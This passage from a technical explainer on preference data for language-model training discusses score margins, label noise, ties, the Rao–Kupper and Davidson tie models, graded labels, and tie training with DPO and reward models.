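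Even studies that use score margins define a narrow margin differently. Many UltraFeedback pairs differ by less than one point, whereas pairs in He and colleagues' narrowest group differ by exactly one point on a whole-number scale, so that group contains no ties. That may be why it did almost as well as their moderate group.

**The labels.** When the same scores determine both the margin and the winner, a narrow margin identifies the very labels that the scorer is most likely to have got wrong. In the earlier example where half of the variance in scores is error, the following share of labels is wrong at each score margin, with $s$ again the spread in true quality:

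| Score margin | 0.5$s$ | 1$s$ | 2$s$ | 4$s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 40% | 31% | 16% | 2% |

These error rates would produce the decline that Pang and colleagues found from wide to narrow margins, even if close comparisons were valuable in themselves. Landesberg's direct comparisons of responses with equal scores suggest that a better judge might recover some of that value.

Yang and colleagues' experiment has the opposite bias. PairRM provided both the labels and the measure of success, so no label was wrong by that measure. Human annotators would find some of the selected pairs hard to judge, and Yang and colleagues note that they did not count the extra effort.

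The experiments differ in whether they hold the number of pairs fixed. Gao and colleagues got better results with half the data, so a larger dataset cannot explain their gain. In the study by Tsai and colleagues, the largest set was 82 times the size of the smallest, and any benefit from wider margins had to make up for the lost data. If close pairs are free to collect, the useful test is whether adding them helps, as in Gao and colleagues' study. If each label costs money, the comparison has to use the same number of labels throughout, as Yang and colleagues did.

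A reward model has to learn how people trade one quality off against another, and comparisons with an obvious winner rarely show this, as the Fisher information also predicts. A policy mainly has to become more likely to write good responses. It can learn this from obvious comparisons if the chosen responses are good enough, and a wrong label pushes it directly towards worse ones. Gooding and Mansoor's argument for including hard comparisons therefore applies most clearly to developers who train a reward model first, and only if they have enough human votes to know which comparisons are hard.

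## Tie options, graded labels and discarded pairs

How well a developer can recognise hard comparisons depends on which answers the annotators can give. Suppose ten annotators compare two poems about goldfish. The developer can make them pick a winner (a forced choice), let them declare a tie, or ask for a graded label such as "slightly better". The table gives invented but plausible results for three situations.

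| What the annotators see | Forced choice | With a tie option | Graded label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 5 for A, 5 for B | 10 ties | 5 "slightly better" each way |
| A small advantage for A, easy to miss | 6 for A, 4 for B | 3 for A, 1 for B, 6 ties | 6 "slightly better" for A, 4 for B |
| A clear difference, but opposite tastes | 5 for A, 5 for B | 5 for A, 5 for B | 5 "significantly better" each way |

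The forced choices look almost the same in every row. A tie option shows whether annotators see a difference. Grades show the conflicting tastes in the last row, but they cannot separate guesses from weak preferences unless the scale includes a tie. Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so a forced choice would record only a single winner for each row.

More votes of the same kind would not solve this. *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, by Saravanan, Salla and Kota, proves that anonymous forced choices determine only how far people lean towards one response overall. Such votes cannot show how much of the disagreement would persist if the same people judged again, or how many people would rather not choose. An option to abstain reveals how many have no preference, and repeat votes from the same annotators reveal how much disagreement persists. For example, about a quarter of annotators will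 pick A both times if everyone is guessing, but half will if half firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

### How common ties are and what they mean

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) counted the ties in two widely used datasets. GPT-4 gave both responses the same score in 17.0% of the 383,000 possible pairs in UltraFeedback. In a dataset of Chatbot Arena conversations, users declared a tie 29.4% of the time. These shares measure different things, because equal scores can occur when a judge reuses a few round numbers, whereas a user who clicks "tie" has compared the two responses directly.

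A dataset can label one response as better even when both have the same score. In Hugging Face's version of UltraFeedback, 12.1% of pairs have equal scores. For example, two responses to a question about Ninette de Valois's profession both scored 8.5. Both describe her as a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, but one is labeled chosen and the other rejected.

A tie between two responses does not mean that the models behind them are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three Chatbot Arena datasets in which 30% to 40% of comparisons were draws. Rating systems borrowed from chess and video games treat a draw as evidence of equal ability and move the two models' ratings closer together. When the researchers left the ratings unchanged after draws, four such systems predicted later outcomes more accurately, with relative gains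 of 0.5% to 3.0%. Leaving out the same number of comparisons at random had almost no effect.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as common on the easiest prompts as in other comparisons, and 1.35 times as common on the most objective ones. If 35% of other comparisons are draws, the rates for these two groups are about 48% and 47%. Draws were less common than average on the most subjective prompts, possibly because people react more strongly to creative writing.

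The share of draws barely depended on how close the two models' ratings were, except that draws were slightly rarer among the most unequal tenth of pairings. The normal model predicts a much larger effect, but it assumes that one model's advantage is the same on every prompt, and the stronger model has little room to do better on easy prompts.

### Discarding close pairs

The simplest way to handle close pairs is to discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Llama 3 team trained with DPO only on pairs in which annotators had graded the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". NVIDIA's milder rule for HelpSteer3-Preference excludes a pair from reward-model training only if its overall preference is zero.

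NVIDIA's six-step preference scale has no tie option, so a zero appears in the data only after annotators' scores are averaged and rounded. If two annotators slightly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the average is 0.33, which rounds to zero. Discarding the zeros therefore removes some pairs on which two of the three annotators agreed.

Stiennon and colleagues reached a different conclusion in work on Reddit summaries, where labelers also recorded how confident they were. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training the reward model, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. An unsure labeler is usually right more than half the time, and a reward model can average over many such labels.

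This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Llama 3 rule. Meta had far more comparisons, so it could discard some and still have enough. It also used the comparisons to train a policy with DPO, where wrong labels do more direct harm.

Filtering also changes the mix of prompts. If very easy prompts make up 10% of the data in the example with 48% and 35% draws, discarding every draw reduces their share only slightly, to about 8%. A rule as strict as Meta's could shift the mix much more, particularly if some kinds of prompt rarely produce a clear winner.

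Discarding pairs may have a more serious effect on what a model can learn from the rest. Suppose that on the Bradley–Terry scale, a correct answer is worth 2 points more than an incorrect one, and a friendly tone is worth 0.5. A developer who keeps only pairs with a gap of at least 1 discards every pair in which both answers are correct. In the remaining pairs, the correct answer is always the better one, whatever its tone. Tone still affects the votes, since judges pick the correct answer 92% of the time if it is also friendlier and 82% if it is not. But a label on such a pair carries only about half as much information about tone as a label on two equally correct answers. This could be one reason Gooding and Mansoor's reward model was weaker on coherence and relevance when they trained it only on high-agreement comparisons.

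### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties long before language models existed. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper reasoned that judges cannot perceive very small differences, and so declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold $\alpha$. If $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the strengths of the two responses ($\lambda=e^{r}$, as in the first section) and $\nu=e^{\alpha}$, their model is

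$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\nu\lambda_B},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\lambda_A\lambda_B}{(\lambda_A+\nu\lambda_B)(\lambda_B+\nu\lambda_A)}$$

The first formula, $\sigma(r_A-r_B-\alpha)$, is the Bradley–Terry probability with the threshold $\alpha$ subtracted from the gap. At $\nu=1$, the threshold and the probability of a tie are both zero.

Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970:

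$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}$$

In Davidson's model, $\nu=0$ removes ties. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which requires $\nu=3$ in the Rao–Kupper model and $\nu=1$ in Davidson's. If poem A scores one point higher than poem B, $\lambda_A$ is 2.72 times $\lambda_B$. A then wins with probability $2.72/(2.72+3)$, or 48%, in the Rao–Kupper model and $2.72/(2.72+1+3.30)$, or 39%, in Davidson's. The table gives the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss for several score gaps.

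| Gap in A's favour | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 3 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |

The models differ on how a tie option affects the votes for a winner. At a gap of one, 73% of these votes go to the better poem under Davidson's model, the same as in a forced choice. Under the Rao–Kupper model, 81% do, because judges who would have guessed tend to declare a tie instead. So if a developer offers a tie option and then discards the ties, the remaining labels become more accurate under the Rao–Kupper model but not under Davidson's. Showing the same pairs to two groups of annotators, only one of which can declare ties, would help decide between the models.

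A tie option can also make each label more informative. In the Rao–Kupper model with $\nu=3$, the Fisher information about the gap rises from 0.25 to 0.28 for equally good responses, and from 0.05 to 0.11 at a gap of three. The increase is larger at wide gaps because when a judge doesn't call a tie, that is evidence of a clear difference. These figures assume that all judges use the same threshold for calling a tie, which they probably don't.

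### DPO with ties

Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO by replacing the gap with the DPO margin $m$. For a pair with a winner, the Rao–Kupper version minimises $-\log\sigma(m-\alpha)$. For a tie, it minimises the negative log-probability of a tie, which pulls the margin towards zero. A tie therefore has no effect on the policy when the margin is already zero, whereas ordinary DPO would still push the two responses apart.

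The researchers tested this on Chinese–English and French–English translation with BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model. The model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored each one against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. A third test used Reddit summaries by Pythia-2.8B.

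Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered performance in all three tests. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions, trained on both tied and clear pairs, reached about the same best performance as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model.

The tied pairs also changed how the policies classified unseen pairs. The table shows how often the DPO margins, used with the Rao–Kupper probabilities, gave the correct winner for a clear pair or correctly classified a tie. The pairs are Chinese–English translations, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

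| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao–Kupper version on clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

After training on clear pairs alone, the policy strongly favoured one response in most tied pairs. Its margins on these pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, and a margin of 13 means near certainty. The Rao–Kupper version reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. A developer who discards all ties may therefore get a policy with strong preferences where it should have none, and a benchmark of overall quality might not reveal this.

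For translation, the researchers used BLEURT to label ties, choose winners and measure success, so the experiment does not show how well the method handles pairs that people judge to be tied. For the summaries, they counted a pair as tied if an earlier DPO model gave it the smallest margin of any pair for the same prompt. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that many such pairs have a clear winner that the model has not yet learned to recognise.

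Guo and colleagues' method, TODO, also uses the Rao–Kupper formulas, but with a smaller threshold. They suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5, at which equally good responses tie about a quarter of the time. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and on Chatbot Arena votes, with and without ties, and measured how often it picked the right winner in test pairs.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
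|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| TODO, $\alpha=0.1$ | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| TODO, $\alpha=0.5$ | 77.3% | 76.9% | 77.5% | 77.9% |

With TODO, adding ties slightly lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback and raised it on the Arena data. The ties in the Arena data came from people, so they may be more meaningful than equal GPT-4 scores. The gain on the Arena data was 1.7 points at one threshold and 0.3 at the other. The UltraFeedback test set has 1,500 pairs, so differences of about a point could easily be chance.

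Ties also don't explain all of TODO's advantage. On six standard benchmarks, Mistral-7B averaged 71.0 with TODO and 66.2 with DPO when neither was trained on ties. Adding 10% or 20% ties raised DPO's average to nearly 71, while 30% lowered both methods' results. A moderate share of ties therefore doesn't always harm even ordinary DPO. In Chen and colleagues' translation data, where DPO did do worse, half the pairs were ties.

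### Using the strength of a preference

For Llama 2, Meta used its annotators' grades to train the reward model. It subtracted a fixed amount, $c$, from the difference between the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)-c\big)$$

In the stronger of two versions, $c$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or "unsure". If the reward model scores a "significantly better" response 3 points above the other, the loss is 0.69, whereas it would be 0.05 without subtracting $c$, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

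The effect on accuracy was small. On held-out pairs with the highest grade, the stronger version raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%. On those with the lowest grade, accuracy went from 54.5% to 54.3%. This is expected because $c$ is zero for the lowest grade, so the loss treats these labels just as before. The other grades also start with more weight: when the two scores are equal, a "significantly better" pair has a weight of 0.95 and a "negligibly better" pair has 0.5. The method improves the comparisons that were already easiest. Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

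The values 3, 2, 1 and 0 are also arbitrary. An ordinal model instead estimates from the data where people draw the line between grades. It assumes that an annotator perceives the gap with some random error and picks a grade according to a series of thresholds, $\tau_k$:

$$P(\text{grade } k \text{ or higher})=\sigma(r_A-r_B-\tau_k)$$

Suppose the thresholds lie at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, which gives five grades from "B significantly better" to "A significantly better", with a tie in the middle. If A is better by one point, the model predicts the following labels:

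| A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 35% | 20% | 14% | 5% |

With only three grades and symmetrical thresholds, this is the Rao–Kupper model. When the grades include "slightly better", that label counts as evidence of a small gap, so training penalizes both equal scores and a very large difference. Llama 2's loss, by contrast, only pushes the scores further apart. Its terms also cannot be the probabilities of the grades, because for two equally good responses they would add up to 187% across all the possible labels.

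An ordinal model still assumes that people use the grades in the same way, but one annotator's "slightly" may be another's "significantly". Asking for preferences over preferences avoids this. The judge sees two comparisons and decides which has the clearer winner. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, a developer can train on

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_A-r_B)-(r_C-r_D)\big)$$

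This applies the Bradley–Terry model to the gaps between responses instead of the responses themselves. The developer can use the answers to estimate a margin for each pair in place of Meta's four fixed values. But the judge has to consider four responses to give one answer, and two nearly tied pairs would be as hard to rank as the poems.

### Tie training

Ties can also weaken shortcuts such as the preference for bullet points described earlier. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that collecting more data of the same kind does not remove such a preference.

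This result has an exception. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and ignore bullet points, a reward model that can represent everything the judges care about will eventually give bullet points no weight, because they add nothing to its predictions. But bullet points do help predict the winner early in training, and preference tuning often stops well before the model has fully fitted the data.

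Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy, which adds pairs of equally good responses with balanced labels. The developer either picks the "winner" at random or includes each pair twice, once in each order. The loss function stays the same. Suppose the policy favours the response with bullet points by a DPO margin of 1. A label that agrees has a gradient weight of 0.27, and one that disagrees has a weight of 0.73. The disagreeing labels have more effect, so the margin shrinks towards zero on average.

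A theorem gives the size of the effect in a simple case. Let $w$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and let $v_0$ and $v_t$ measure how much the responses differ in irrelevant features in ordinary pairs and in ties. Tie training then reduces the weight on irrelevant features to at most the following fraction of its original size:

$$\frac{w\,v_0}{w\,v_0+(1-w)\,v_t}$$

With 30% ties that differ as much as ordinary pairs do, the fraction is 70%. If $v_t$ is five times $v_0$, it falls to 32%. The proof has several conditions:

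- The policy's preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
- DPO margins stay small.
- The irrelevant features have no effect on people's true preferences.
- The two responses in a tie have the same relevant features and different irrelevant ones.
- A further stability condition holds, which limits how the ties can interact with the rest of the data.

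A real language model does not meet the first condition, so Moya and colleagues also tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model had to choose the better of two hotels for a user. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while features such as building age and lobby size did not. In the training data, the irrelevant features almost perfectly matched the hotels' true value. The researchers then tested the model with this correlation intact, removed and reversed. The middle row of results comes from their summary of the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*.

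| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two sets of ties were the same size, so the extra data cannot explain the ten-point difference between them in the last column. In a separate test on a small neural network, accuracy when the correlation was reversed stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. It reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

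The researchers knew the exact value of every hotel, but developers do not know the exact value of chatbot responses. If judges overrate bullet points by 0.5, a response with bullet points that seems tied with one without them is actually 0.5 worse. Training on such ties would preserve the bias. The researchers acknowledge that tie training cannot correct mistakes that remain in the most careful judgements available. It can still correct the mistakes of hastier judges, so a developer might have careful judges find the ties and use cheaper labels for everything else.

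They also argue that when two responses are nearly equal, a random label can be better than a judge's. If the responses are equally good but the judge overrates bullet points by 0.5, it will pick the response with bullet points 62% of the time. Training on these choices will teach the policy to favour bullet points, whereas training on random labels would not. Discarding the pair would also avoid this harm, but it would not weaken a preference for bullet points learned elsewhere.

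Some ties are more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning* shows that a tie's effect on the policy update is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the policy's DPO margin on the pair. This factor is about 0.05 at a margin of 0.1 and 0.76 at a margin of 2. The method therefore favours ties on which the policy has a strong preference. It used fewer ties than random selection and reduced reliance on irrelevant features by as much. Yang and colleagues got their best results by selecting pairs with small margins, but they were choosing pairs for a judge to label, not pairs already known to be tied. A large margin can also mean that the responses are not really equal and that the policy's preference reflects a difference the judge missed.

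### Choosing a treatment

An exact tie is worth keeping if the responses differ in something the policy should ignore, such as layout. The developer can train on it using balanced labels or a loss that includes a tie probability. If the responses are almost word for word the same, the policy can learn nothing from the tie, and discarding it saves computing time.

Treating a pair as a tie loses information when there is a small but real difference between the responses. A developer training a reward model can usually keep the label, preferably with its grade. Extra votes help if the disagreement is random. If six of ten annotators prefer A, the developer can include the pair ten times, with A labeled as preferred in six copies and B in four. The loss for that pair is lowest when the model scores A about 0.4 higher than B. For DPO with a single unreliable label per pair, discarding the closest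 pairs is safer, or the developer can train only on the chosen response in those pairs, as MixDPO does.

Split opinions need different treatment, because balanced labels would train the policy to be indifferent to something people care about. If half the annotators want a short answer about necklaces and half want a detailed one, the developer can write clearer instructions for judges or include the user's preference in the prompt. Adding the preference creates two prompts, each with a clearly better answer, so a pair that looked like a tie becomes two useful comparisons.

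With one forced choice per pair, a developer cannot tell which of these cases applies. The developer can check by taking a few hundred pairs from each response source, offering several annotators a tie option, and having the same people judge some pairs again later. Pairs from one policy on easy prompts may be mostly exact ties, while annotators may disagree on most pairs from two models with different styles. The developer can then choose how to treat pairs from each source without collecting extra votes on the whole dataset.
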